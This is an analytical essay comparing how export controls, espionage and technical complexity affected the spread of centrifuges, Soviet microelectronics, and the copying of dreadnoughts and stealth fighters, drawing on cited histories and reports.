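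Iran bought designs and several hundred complete centrifuges in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Iran Watch's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* says that Iran still took years to master the machine and install thousands of them. Even then their output was very low, and often more than 20 per cent failed in a year. The historian Feroz Khan thinks the purchase gave Iran a head start, while Kemp argues that Iran would have done better with the simple Soviet type. The poor performance shows that the design was a bad one to copy, but Iranian engineers might not have been quicker without it. The sale may also have persuaded Iranian leaders to spend more on the programme.

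Buying from Khan also risked exposure, since intelligence agencies were watching him. The United States learned much of what it knew about Libya's programme from Libya's purchases, and it knew little or nothing about the work inside the country. Even so, the programme went undetected for about 16 years. Iraq and South Africa got better help from German engineers working independently of Khan, and Kemp considers these the only two cases in which foreign assistance clearly saved time.

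North Korea first made plutonium in a reactor and later turned to centrifuges. Researchers interviewed by MIT News found that its weapons programme, which once relied heavily on foreign technology, was becoming more independent. They could confirm industrial production of only a few of the critical items. If North Korea can make the rest, export controls will have much less effect on it than they did in Khan's day.

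### Kemp's twenty countries

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) is the fullest test of whether secrecy and controls worked. It covers twenty countries, all of which Kemp names in his chapter for Sokolski, though news reports at the time mentioned 21 programmes. Kemp studied documents and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran.

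Seventeen of the twenty began with small, simple machines that export controls did not effectively cover. Fourteen developed a centrifuge good enough for weapons without foreign assistance. Where Kemp knew the dates, they took 25 months on average to get a basic machine ready for mass production, and most took one to three years. The American and British teams that started in 1960 never had more than 15 technical staff and finished in about 15 months. Australia was the slowest at almost six years, but it began with three people and never employed more than six.

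These times look much shorter than Union Carbide's because Kemp counts only the time until the machine is ready to be manufactured, while the company estimated the time until a plant could produce bomb material.

Kemp concludes that technology was a barrier until the 1970s and 1980s, when once-advanced work became ordinary engineering. Controls can delay a determined state and deny it the best machines, but they cannot stop it from building basic ones. He wants governments to concentrate on why states seek nuclear weapons, including the threats they face and the prestige they hope to gain.

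The evidence for the spread of basic centrifuges is strong, but "without foreign assistance" needs qualifying because nearly all of these countries had Zippe's reports, which the American government had paid for and released. Their success shows how little secrecy could do after publication. It doesn't show how long the secret would have lasted if the commission had classified the reports in 1958, although by then the former prisoners had already taken the design to West Germany and the Netherlands.

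The sample also limits what Kemp can say about poorer countries. He criticises other analysts for drawing lessons only from the latest cases of proliferation, but nearly all of his own twenty cases are countries that succeeded. About half were rich and industrialised, such as Japan and Sweden. The sample omits countries that considered centrifuges and gave up early, so his claim that almost any state could build them is less certain than his finding that many states built them.

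### The value of delay

Someone who accepts all of Kemp's findings can still defend export controls, because slowing a programme leaves more time to discover it and to negotiate. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, broadly agrees with Kemp but notes that controls force states to develop the technology themselves and spend time on problems a supplier could have solved. Kemp does not want to abolish controls either. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he thinks they help to contain high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and can add to the difficulties of a government that already runs research badly.

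Libya is the clearest example of such a government. It had a centrifuge programme before it dealt with Khan, but even with his help it never managed to organise steady development. It eventually gave up the programme in return for sanctions relief and better relations with the West. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that Iraq was "possibly" another case where a state's own institutions held it back.

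Iraq is harder to judge because the Gulf War of 1991 interrupted its centrifuge programme before anyone could see whether it would have succeeded. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, which seems to have made the government more determined and led it to develop centrifuges in secret. Foreign intelligence services missed the programme, and inspectors learned of it only after Iraq's defeat. Bad management may have slowed the work, and any delay of a year or two before the war, whether from controls or Iraq's own bureaucracy, turned out to matter a great deal.

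Controls on Pakistan's purchases also delayed its centrifuge program, but the governments that gained this time were unwilling to press Pakistan hard enough to make it stop.

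## Soviet microelectronics under Western export controls

From 1962 the Soviet Union ran a large state programme to make computer chips, and its spies and smugglers brought home thousands of Western designs and machines. It narrowed the gap with the West for a time but was still years behind in the late 1980s. Chips improve so quickly that an old design soon loses most of its value, whereas a country that copies an old centrifuge can still enrich uranium with it decades later.

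A chip, or integrated circuit, puts many transistors and their connections on a single piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of the American company Texas Instruments made one of the first in 1958. The Soviet Union soon made simple chips too, so the United States and its allies had a monopoly only on the most advanced chips and the best machines for making them. They protected that monopoly with export controls.

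### CoCom and its growing list

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began in 1949. Its members were the United States, most of the other NATO countries and Japan. They met in Paris to agree on lists of technology that none of them would freely sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers, software, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. Some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade, so CoCom was an informal understanding, like the centrifuge agreement of 1960.

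*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, Texas National Security Review, 2025) judges that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its list was narrow. The list was hard to keep narrow because so much advanced technology is dual-use. In 1976 a Pentagon panel under Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments argued that the know-how to design and manufacture a product mattered more than the product. The panel even considered ordinary commercial computers a danger, because using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. The Defense Department then drew up its own list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas and pressed US allies to control more of them. In the 1980s it was still insisting on controls for personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

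American presidents also used export controls to punish Soviet behaviour. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet pipeline. European governments were furious and told their companies to fulfil the contracts.

CoCom members kept asking for exceptions, and during the détente of the 1970s the committee dealt with thousands of requests a year. The Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped make Soviet missiles more accurate. Some important materials were not on the control list. Until 1980 the Soviet Union could legally buy silicon pure enough for chips, and it bought hundreds of tons, according to the US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985).

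### Zelenograd and the decision to copy

Soviet engineers were already working to make electronics smaller when the American invention of the chip gave them a better method. *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics* (Malashevich and Malashevich, 2011), an insider history, traces this work to a military design bureau in the early 1950s. By 1962 a factory in Riga was producing a chip of its own.

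Alexander Shokin, who ran the Soviet electronics industry, wanted a single centre where scientists could design chips and develop the materials and machines for making them. In May 1962 he arranged for the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to visit a Leningrad design bureau, where engineers showed Khrushchev a tiny radio and a small computer. Khrushchev approved the plan, and a decree of 8 August 1962 placed the centre in a new town near Moscow, soon named Zelenograd. By 1971 the centre employed 12,800 people. In 1976 it headed a group of 39 enterprises in several cities, with almost 80,000 employees.

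The head of the Leningrad bureau, Filipp Staros, was an American. Physics Today (1985) reported that he and his colleague Joseph Berg were really Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr, engineers who had belonged to the same communist cell as Julius Rosenberg. American accounts sometimes treat the pair as the founders of Soviet microelectronics. Malashevich and Malashevich reject this and quote Zelenograd directors who say that Staros hardly ever appeared there. But one of those directors says the Leningrad bureau supplied his institute's first thin-film deposition machines, which saved two or three years. Staros and Berg therefore gave Zelenograd a useful start, though Shokin and other Soviet officials did more to build it.

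Boris Malin, a Soviet semiconductor expert, came home from a year of study in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments SN-51, one of the first chips on sale in the United States. CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025), which quotes the historian Chris Miller, recounts how Shokin put the chip under a microscope and told his engineers to copy it. Copying later became normal, and the Defense Department traced most Soviet chips to Western originals. The Soviet version of Intel's 8080A processor, the KR580IK80A, even kept some of the American part number.

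Soviet engineers could also design good computers of their own. The BESM-6, which first ran in 1968, was faster than all but the most powerful Western computers, according to The Digital Antiquarian's *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). But it used separate transistors when Western manufacturers were moving to chips. The Soviet Union's main series of large computers in the 1970s, called Ryad, copied IBM's. Copying reduced the risk of failure, as it had when Stalin chose the American bomb design, but it also meant waiting for IBM to release each new model.

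### Directorate T and the Farewell documents

Western governments learned the extent of Soviet technology espionage in 1981, when French intelligence recruited Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss 1996) reports that Vetrov, whom the French code-named Farewell, photographed and handed over 4,000 KGB documents. He worked for Directorate T, the KGB branch that collected foreign science and technology. Weiss dates its creation to 1970, while Lind and Mastanduno, following Miller, put it in 1963.

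The Defense Department's 1985 report, which Lind and Mastanduno say drew on the Farewell documents, describes how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology. Designers in twelve defense industries requested the Western equipment or documents they needed. The Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development, compiled the requests into a list, set aside money and divided the work among the KGB, the GRU, East European intelligence services and several civilian bodies. In the late 1970s its annual fund was about half a billion roubles, which the department valued at $1.4 billion. The KGB's Directorate T had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad.

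The collectors sent home about 100,000 documents a year, of which roughly 90 per cent were unclassified, including conference papers and research reports. But some stolen documents were very valuable. The Soviets estimated that papers on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved them five years of work on a similar radar.

Estimates of how often the collectors succeeded differ. The Defense Department says they met about a third of the requests each year, while Weiss says Directorate T's field officers met between two thirds and three quarters of theirs. The two counts may cover different collectors and periods. The list of requests also grew by about 15 per cent a year, so the military was requesting foreign technology faster than spies could supply it.

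Weiss, a National Security Council staff member, proposed using Vetrov's shopping list against the KGB. The CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI arranged for Soviet buyers to obtain products that looked genuine but would later fail. According to Weiss, altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and faulty plans disrupted chemical plants. The documents also led Western governments to expel or expose about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Vetrov killed a fellow KGB officer in a Moscow park, investigators discovered his spying, and he was executed in 1983, before most of these events.

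Weiss claims that Soviet technology collection in Europe collapsed and never recovered, but he was describing the success of his own idea. The Defense Department wrote more cautiously in 1985 that Western measures had made Soviet intelligence's work harder.

### Front companies and milling machines

Soviet chip factories also needed a lot of machinery, so the Soviet foreign trade ministry and intelligence officers working under its cover ran a second operation to buy controlled equipment through private traders. The traders falsified licences, invented customers and shipped goods through third countries. The Defense Department counted more than 300 participating firms in over 30 countries. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s, the Soviets obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment, some of them legally.

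Richard Mueller, a West German, at one time controlled more than 75 companies in Europe and the United States. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least tens of millions of dollars. Late in 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven large VAX computers, which engineers could use to design chips. His front companies in South Africa and West Germany had bought them from the United States. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment on its way east.

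In the best-known breach of CoCom's rules, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. The Soviet navy's existing propellers were noisy, which made its submarines easier to track. American analysts identified the new propellers in 1987. Toshiba had earlier refused to sell, but changed its mind when it learned that French companies were supplying similar machines. French officials later said that the French machines were only "slightly above" the CoCom limits and that the system did not work very well anyway.

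This sale did more immediate damage than many stolen chip designs because the shipyard could use the milling machines without having to copy them. The propellers it made would stay quiet even after Toshiba released a better machine.

### How far behind the Soviet Union was

The most quoted figures come from the Defense Department's 1985 report, which put the overall Western lead in microelectronics at 10–12 years in the mid-1970s and 4–6 years a decade later. The report attributes the decline mainly to Western manufacturing equipment but does not explain how the lead was measured. The department was also arguing for tighter controls, which gave it a reason to stress Soviet gains.

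The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret assessment written six months earlier, measured the American lead by comparing the dates when American and Soviet manufacturers first delivered equivalent civilian products. It warned that this method understated the lead, because a first delivery reveals little about a product's quality or how many units followed. Accounting for both would have added at least several years. Weiss cites a much higher figure for the lead, given in 1994 by Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev.

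| Estimate | Technology | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, for the mid-1970s | Microelectronics overall | 10–12 years |
| Defense Department, for 1985 | Microelectronics overall | 4–6 years |
| CIA, for late 1984 | Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| CIA, for late 1984 | Semiconductor memory | 3–5 years |
| CIA, for late 1984 | Magnetic disks | About 10 years |
| Sagdeev, writing in 1994 | Computers and microelectronics | 15 years |

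The two American estimates for the mid-1980s agree on microprocessors, but the CIA expected the gap to widen over the rest of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says* reported that the Pentagon still saw a sizeable American advantage in microelectronics in 1988.

Only one official seems to have quantified what export controls achieved. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He was judging his own programme, and his figure is hard to reconcile with the department's later claim that the lead in the mid-1970s was 10 to 12 years, unless he meant only the part of the lead that controls had added.

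Another common figure comes from John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, who said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. This is a share of the technology acquired from the West, not of all Soviet military technology, and it includes information that intelligence officers gathered openly. The Defense Department later put the intelligence services' share at 60 to 70 per cent of all the material collected for the weapons programme and about 90 per cent of the most valuable items.

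### Why the copies came too late

Suppose that chip performance doubles every two years and that copying a chip takes five. By the time the copy is finished, the leader's newest chips perform 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times as well as the original, so even a perfect copy is far behind. The table shows the results for a copier that starts on the leader's newest chip every five years.

| Year | Leader's newest chip | Copier's newest chip |
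|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none |
| 5 | 5.7 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 181 | 32 |

A country that starts 12 years behind can cut its lag to five years by copying, but after that it only keeps pace with the leader. This may have happened to the Soviet Union. The copied microprocessors in the CIA's assessment appeared about four to seven years after the American originals, so copying alone would have left the country roughly four to six years behind. The lag mattered less for the atomic bomb, because the 1945 American design could still destroy a city when the Soviet Union copied it four years later.

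If copying slows to seven years per copy, the lag grows to more than a factor of 11. The Defense Department expected copying to slow as chips became more complex, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together, and master manufacturing steps that a finished chip does not reveal. *Control of Soviet access to computer technology* (1985) points out that the Soviets now had to copy hardware and software again each time the West updated them.

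Zelenograd's engineers usually could not copy Western designs exactly because they had different materials and equipment, so they adapted the designs to what their factories could make. Many Soviet processors divided the work of a single chip among several simpler ones. The CIA saw this as a sign of weak manufacturing, since Western companies considered the approach inefficient for chips of that type.

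A factory in Yerevan, Armenia, shows how little good equipment could achieve by itself. The Soviet Union bought it complete from a Japanese company, with extensive documentation, to make plated-wire memory, an early way of storing data. The factory could produce 120 million bits of memory a year but made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, under five per cent of its capacity. The CIA's sources blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals rather than the Japanese machines. The technology was also out of date, as the Japanese company had stopped making such memory in 1976, the year it handed over the factory.

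Weak civilian demand made it harder for Soviet factories to improve. Companies in the non-communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. American manufacturers said high volume helped them find the production steps that ruined the most chips. Sales to millions of customers also helped Western companies pay for new factories. Soviet factories sold mainly to the state, and some officials feared computers in private hands would weaken their control of information.

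Soviet managers also had little reason to adopt new technology. The government judged them by whether they met production quotas, and installing a new process could make them miss one. Secrecy prevented institutes from learning about one another's work, so they often duplicated it. Industries that could import freely had the same trouble absorbing technology. In an example that Lind and Mastanduno take from the economist Philip Hanson, Soviet managers made a British supplier of chemical equipment rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify turning the valve three times anticlockwise with both hands.

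These problems also explain why there was no arms race in chips in the usual sense. American companies improved their chips to compete with each other and with Japanese companies, and would have done so even if the Soviet Union had made none.

### East Germany's spies and its megabit chip

East Germany offers a better test of what espionage can add, because its intelligence service left detailed records. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) took the information that East German informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989 and matched it to industries. They tested whether the East German industries that received more information gained on their West German counterparts in total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

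Espionage narrowed East Germany's gap with West Germany. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* estimates that without it, East German productivity at the end of the Cold War would have been 13.3 per cent lower relative to West Germany's. Most of the gain came from a few pieces of high-quality information. Industries that were already close to the West German level gained most, presumably because they had the skill and equipment to use what the spies sent. Measuring output per worker instead gave similar results.

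An earlier draft of the study found that espionage had an overall effect of 10.3 per cent and raised productivity in electronics by 41 per cent. The American technology think tank ITIF (2020) reported those figures and noted that West Germany was 3.6 times as productive as East Germany by the end. If that ratio uses the same measure as the final estimate, it would have been about 4.2 without espionage. Espionage was therefore very good value for money, but it left most of the productivity gap in place.

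If planners gave a favoured industry extra money as well as stolen information, some of the estimated effect of espionage may have come from the money. Espionage may also have weakened East Germany's own research by giving institutes less reason to solve problems themselves, and this harm might take years to appear. In its summary of the published article, ITIF (2022) says that spying produced fewer breakthroughs than direct research.

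East Germany's leaders spent billions of marks on microelectronics. In 1988 they celebrated a one-megabit memory chip as proof that the country could keep up. American and Japanese companies had already made prototypes of such chips by March 1985, when the CIA wrote its assessment. East Germany had built samples but had not reached mass production when the state collapsed. Even if it had, its chips would have had to compete with Japanese ones already on the market.

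### CoCom or the Soviet economy

Most researchers who have compared the two explanations put more weight on the Soviet economy. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it wanted and failed mainly because it could not absorb that technology, a weakness they do not see in China today. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, reach a similar conclusion. They note that the gap did not close between 1969, when the United States relaxed its controls, and 1979, when it tightened them.

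The Defense Department's figures weaken that argument. They show the gap shrinking by about half from the mid-1970s, partly during the years of looser controls. But much of the equipment arrived illegally, so the timing cannot show how much the looser controls helped.

Hanson thought CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it delayed progress. Malashevich and Malashevich, who write from inside the industry, also give CoCom more weight. An American chipmaker could buy instruments, materials and precision machines from specialists in several countries, while Zelenograd had to develop nearly all of them itself. They argue that smuggled equipment came in quantities too small to replace an industry, but this is hard to reconcile with the Defense Department's count of thousands of machines. They also describe CoCom as one cause of the shortage of suppliers,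 so the two explanations overlap.

The Soviet economy still seems a more important cause of the lag in microelectronics than export controls. The Soviet system, not CoCom, created the production quotas and the secrecy between institutes, and the Yerevan factory failed to produce much even though the Soviets had bought it complete. By 1987 Gorbachev was counting on microelectronics, among other technologies, to revive the economy, but the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* found that the way managers ran Soviet industry was still an obstacle.

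The controls also had less effect on the armed forces, their main target, than on civilian industry and the East European allies, which had to cope with shortages. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects, which needed few of them.

Controls probably made the most difference to very large computers, which the military wanted for nuclear weapons calculations and code-breaking. President Nixon banned their export to communist countries in March 1974, at the height of détente. American companies delivered the first commercial supercomputer in 1976, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet one before 1985. Weiss says that Soviet spies never obtained the designs for one and Soviet engineers could not build one. Without the ban, the Soviet Union might have bought one.

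## Dreadnoughts and stealth fighters: how long a lead in complex weapons lasts

The British battleship HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship less than three years later. The American F-22, a fighter that is very hard to detect by radar, entered service in 2005. China fielded its answer, the J-20, about twelve years later, and it was still the weaker aircraft. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that rivals can no longer copy them quickly, even with stolen plans. China has built hundreds of J-20s since then, so there is now more evidence to test their argument against.

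### A battleship built in fourteen months

Dreadnought carried ten 12-inch guns, while most battleships of the time carried four heavy guns and a mixture of smaller ones. Heavy guns of one size made long-range fire easier to correct, because gunners could judge their aim from the splashes without confusing one kind of shell with another. Steam turbines replaced the usual piston engines and drove the ship at 21 knots, about three knots faster than its predecessors.

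Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, wanted the ship at sea before other countries could react, and the navy kept the details secret. Portsmouth dockyard laid the keel in October 1905, launched the hull in February 1906 and finished the ship that December. The dockyard saved time by stockpiling materials and by taking gun mountings ordered for two other battleships.

But the main idea was already public. Vittorio Cuniberti, an Italian naval engineer, had proposed an all-big-gun battleship in a British naval annual in 1903, and the US Congress authorised two such ships in March 1905, before Britain had started its own. The German navy knew of the concept from 1903. According to Gilli and Gilli, it ignored intelligence about the British ship, and its yards kept working on older designs until late 1905. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German building programme, feared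 that larger ships would cost more than the programme's political supporters would accept.

Germany began building its first four dreadnoughts in the summer of 1907, and the first, Nassau, entered service in October 1909. It had twelve heavy guns but still used piston engines, because Tirpitz had obstructed German research on turbines. By 1910 or 1911 even German companies without foreign partners were making good turbines, and the first German battleship to use them entered service in 1912.

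Germany overtook Britain in some respects. Six inches of armour from the German steelmaker Krupp gave about as much protection as eight inches of British armour. The German navy bought a leading British rangefinder to test against its own, and found that the two performed similarly. By the Gillis' figures, 2.45 per cent of British shots and 2.3 per cent of German shots hit at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Other counts put the German rate higher, which would strengthen their point.

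### The race that Dreadnought joined

The Anglo-German naval race was under way before Dreadnought existed, though the ship changed what each side needed to build. Navy laws of 1898 and 1900 had already committed Germany to a large battle fleet, which Tirpitz hoped would be strong enough to make Britain reluctant to fight.

The Dreadnought also reduced the value of Britain's existing fleet. In 1897 Britain had 62 battleships in service or under construction, 50 more than Germany. Once navies counted only the new type, Britain had one ship and no other navy had any. Fisher's critics accused him of throwing away a lead that had taken decades to build. His defenders replied that other countries were about to build such ships anyway and that British yards could build them faster. The American plans of 1905 suggest that his defenders were right, and that if Britain had waited, it would have lost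 the value of its old fleet without gaining a head start.

In 1908 Germany raised its building rate to four large warships a year. British ministers believed that Germany was secretly building even faster, and after a public campaign in 1909 they ordered eight ships in a single year. Germany had in fact sped up much less than they feared. In 1912 the two governments discussed limits, but Germany wanted a British promise of neutrality in return, and the talks failed.

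The race was expensive for both countries. Nassau cost about 37 million marks, about 50% more than the previous class of German battleship, and Germany had to widen the Kiel Canal so the new ships could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea. Germany's naval spending roughly doubled between 1905 and 1913. Britain's annual naval budget rose from about £32 million in 1906–07 to more than £51 million in 1914–15. As war with France and Russia became more likely, Germany shifted money to its army. Britain had lost its technical lead within a few years, but when war began it still had more ships, with 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (a faster type with thinner armour) to Germany's 17.

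### How stealth works

Radar finds an aircraft by sending out radio waves and picking up the echo. A stealth aircraft has a shape that reflects most of the waves away from the radar and coatings that absorb some of the rest. Engineers express the strength of the echo as a radar cross-section, and the radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of that number.

Suppose a radar can detect an ordinary fighter, with a cross-section of 10 square metres, at 200 kilometres. A stealth fighter with a cross-section of 0.001 square metres, ten thousand times smaller, can come within 20 kilometres before the same radar detects it. If a badly fitted panel adds 0.015 square metres to each aircraft's cross-section, the ordinary fighter's detection range barely changes, but the stealth fighter's doubles to 40 kilometres. These numbers are invented, but Gilli and Gilli note that three loose screws,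 sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch, can spoil a real aircraft's stealth.

The first operational stealth aircraft was the American F-117, an attack plane that entered service in 1983 and remained secret until 1988. The F-22 added high manoeuvrability, computers that combine data from many sensors, and supercruise, the ability to fly faster than sound without the fuel-hungry afterburners that other fighters need. Aviation writers call fighters with most of these features fifth-generation.

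| Leader's weapon | In service | Follower's weapon | In service | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dreadnought** | 1906 | Nassau, without turbines | 1909 | About 3 years |
| **Dreadnought** | 1906 | Kaiser, with turbines | 1912 | Just under 6 years |
| **F-22** | 2005 | J-20, less stealthy and without supercruise | 2017 | About 12 years |
| **F-117** | 1983 | J-20, a different kind of aircraft | 2017 | About 34 years |

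China started its stealth fighter programme in the late 1990s, several years after F-117s bombed Baghdad in the 1991 Gulf War. The American lead very probably influenced that decision, but China was also replacing old Soviet-designed aircraft and would have wanted better fighters anyway. According to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), China also invested heavily in layered air defences and in sensors that might detect stealth aircraft. Serbia had shown that such detection was possible in 1999, when it shot down an F-117 with a Soviet-designed missile.

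### What China learned and stole

The theory behind stealth was public before the aircraft existed. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis recall that in 1962 a Soviet physicist explained in a scientific journal how to reduce radar reflections. American engineers later published technical details, and China and Russia examined the wreck of the F-117 lost in Serbia.

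China also stole a great deal of American military data. Gilli and Gilli write that Chinese hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about 50 terabytes, including designs of stealth fighters. In a separate case, Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on American military aircraft. The National Interest's *Stolen Secrets* argues that his correspondence and the timing of changes to the J-20 point to the use of stolen designs, but acknowledges that Pentagon officials and aviation specialists still disagree about this.

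The dates limit what these thefts could have contributed. The J-20 programme began about a decade before the first hack, and the aircraft first flew in January 2011, so its designers must have settled the basic shape while the thefts were still going on. Stolen data could have helped them more with later refinements, such as coatings, sensors and changes between prototypes.

### The Gillis' argument

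Gilli and Gilli first point out that more complex weapons have more ways to go wrong. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two components might interfere with each other, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of components. Three hundred components make about 45,000 pairs, while 300,000 make about 45 billion. In most pairs, the components never affect each other, but engineers have to find the exceptions. Software has grown even faster, from 1,000 lines of code in an American fighter of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the newer F-35.

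More complex weapons need a more specialised industry. Before 1914 a good civilian manufacturer could move into weapons quickly. Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting, and Krupp could apply its knowledge of steel to warships. Makers of modern weapons use tools, test sites and skills that have few civilian uses. For example, a spy ring told the Soviet Union how American shipyards made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet shipyards could not make the propellers accurately enough until they had Toshiba's milling machines.

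Complexity also makes more of the necessary knowledge tacit and spreads it among so many people that no one person can pass it all on. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. One man could explain the main ideas of the gas centrifuge to Dutch designers, but a defector from the F-35 programme could describe only a small part of the aircraft. Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. When the United States wanted to refurbish its submarine warheads, it could not reproduce a material code-named Fogbank, because few records existed and most of the experts had left. Recovering the process took about ten years and more than $90 million.

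The Gillis conclude that copying no longer saves much time or money, because a country must first build most of the industry the leader has and then discover many of the same problems for itself.

"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" argues that complex weapons have become harder to copy, and tests this on two cases chosen to be hard for the theory. Germany had little experience of building advanced battleships, a hostile naval bureaucracy and limited access to British know-how, yet it matched Britain's dreadnoughts in three to five years. China had an economy that grew about thirtyfold between 1991 and 2017, foreign investment, Russian and Israeli help, and stolen plans, but after twenty years it had not matched American stealth fighters. If globalisation and hacking had made copying easier, China should have caught up faster than Germany.

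Some of their supporting evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate by the analysts Gabe Collins and Andrew Erickson that a J-20 costs $100 million to $120 million and an F-22 about $143 million. They calculate a saving of 14 to 20 per cent from these prices, but the correct figure is 16 to 30 per cent. They also cite an American finding that restarting F-22 production would cost $10 billion, and treat this as the price of copying one's own aircraft. Much of that money would have gone on reopening factories and finding suppliers, which would be expensive even if no knowledge had been lost.

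### The trouble with jet engines

Jet engines are the best evidence for the Gillis' argument. The turbine blades of a modern engine spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal with fine channels inside for cooling air, then coat it with ceramic. A stolen drawing can show a blade's shape but not how to cast thousands that will not crack, much as Soviet engineers could not learn how to manufacture a chip by examining a finished one.

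China had Western and Russian jet engines to study but still struggled for decades to build its own. The engines in its copy of the Russian Su-27 fighter at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the original. China spent about $22 billion on military jet engines between 2010 and 2015. The engine it wanted for the J-20, the WS-15, had serious problems, including an explosion in a 2015 ground test. The first J-20s therefore flew with Russian engines, and others later received the WS-10, an older Chinese type. At an air show in Zhuhai in November 2018, three of the four J-20s on display were using Russian engines again, which the Gillis took as a sign that the Chinese ones were unreliable.

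China made progress on its engines soon after their article appeared. It showed a J-20 with Chinese engines at Zhuhai in 2021, and *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) reports that an improved WS-10 became the main engine for new aircraft. A prototype reportedly flew with two WS-15s in 2023. But when the upgraded J-20A rehearsed for the Zhuhai show on 4 December 2026, the aircraft that observers could identify still had WS-10s. Newdick thinks this could mean either that the WS-15 still has problems or that the air force considers later WS-10s good enough.

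The difference matters mainly for supercruise. *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A* (Li, 2026) quotes a Chinese commentator who credits domestic engines with sustained supersonic cruise but does not say which engine. Newdick writes that the WS-15 is *intended* to provide supercruise. If no J-20 in service can supercruise yet, the F-22's lead in this capability has already lasted 21 years.

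### Was it a fair comparison?

Robert Farley, an American political scientist, asked whether the dreadnought was simply an easier kind of innovation to copy. He also argued in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the Gillis neglected export controls, intellectual property law and the arms trade. Governments impose controls because they believe rivals could otherwise use what they buy. If Farley is right, some of the delay that the Gillis attribute to complexity came from American law, and comparing their two cases cannot separate the law's effect from that of complexity.

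The countries also started from different positions. Germany built worse battleships than Britain before 1906, but it had some of the best steel and chemical companies in the world. When China began work on a stealth fighter, it had only built combat aircraft based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. It had to learn to make an ordinary modern fighter at the same time, and would probably have needed longer than Germany even if the F-22 had been a simpler machine.

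The experience of Japan and Russia suggests that complexity matters too. Japan led the world in many high technologies and had made weapons with the United States for decades, but its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16 on which it was based and cost at least twice as much. Russia inherited most of the Soviet aircraft industry, but its first production stealth fighter did not reach the air force until the end of 2020, fifteen years after the F-22. Russia's delay was partly due to a shortage of money in the 1990s, but that does not explain Japan's disappointing result.

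Farley also pointed out that China was ahead of every country except the United States. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat that second place may be worth little, because small defects can expose an aircraft to enemy radar and aircraft must become stealthier as sensors improve. Their argument works well for a fight between a J-20 and an F-22, but less well for a J-20 sent to attack tankers and radar aircraft far from the front, or one facing a neighbour that has no stealth fighters.

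### Hundreds of J-20s

The Gillis wrote in 2019 that China was struggling to match even Russian fighters. In October 2020 the British defence think tank RUSI judged in *Russian and Chinese Combat Air Trends* that China's combat aircraft industry was outstripping Russia's. China then had about 50 J-20s and was building around 20 a year, though RUSI describes those 50 aircraft as technologically immature.

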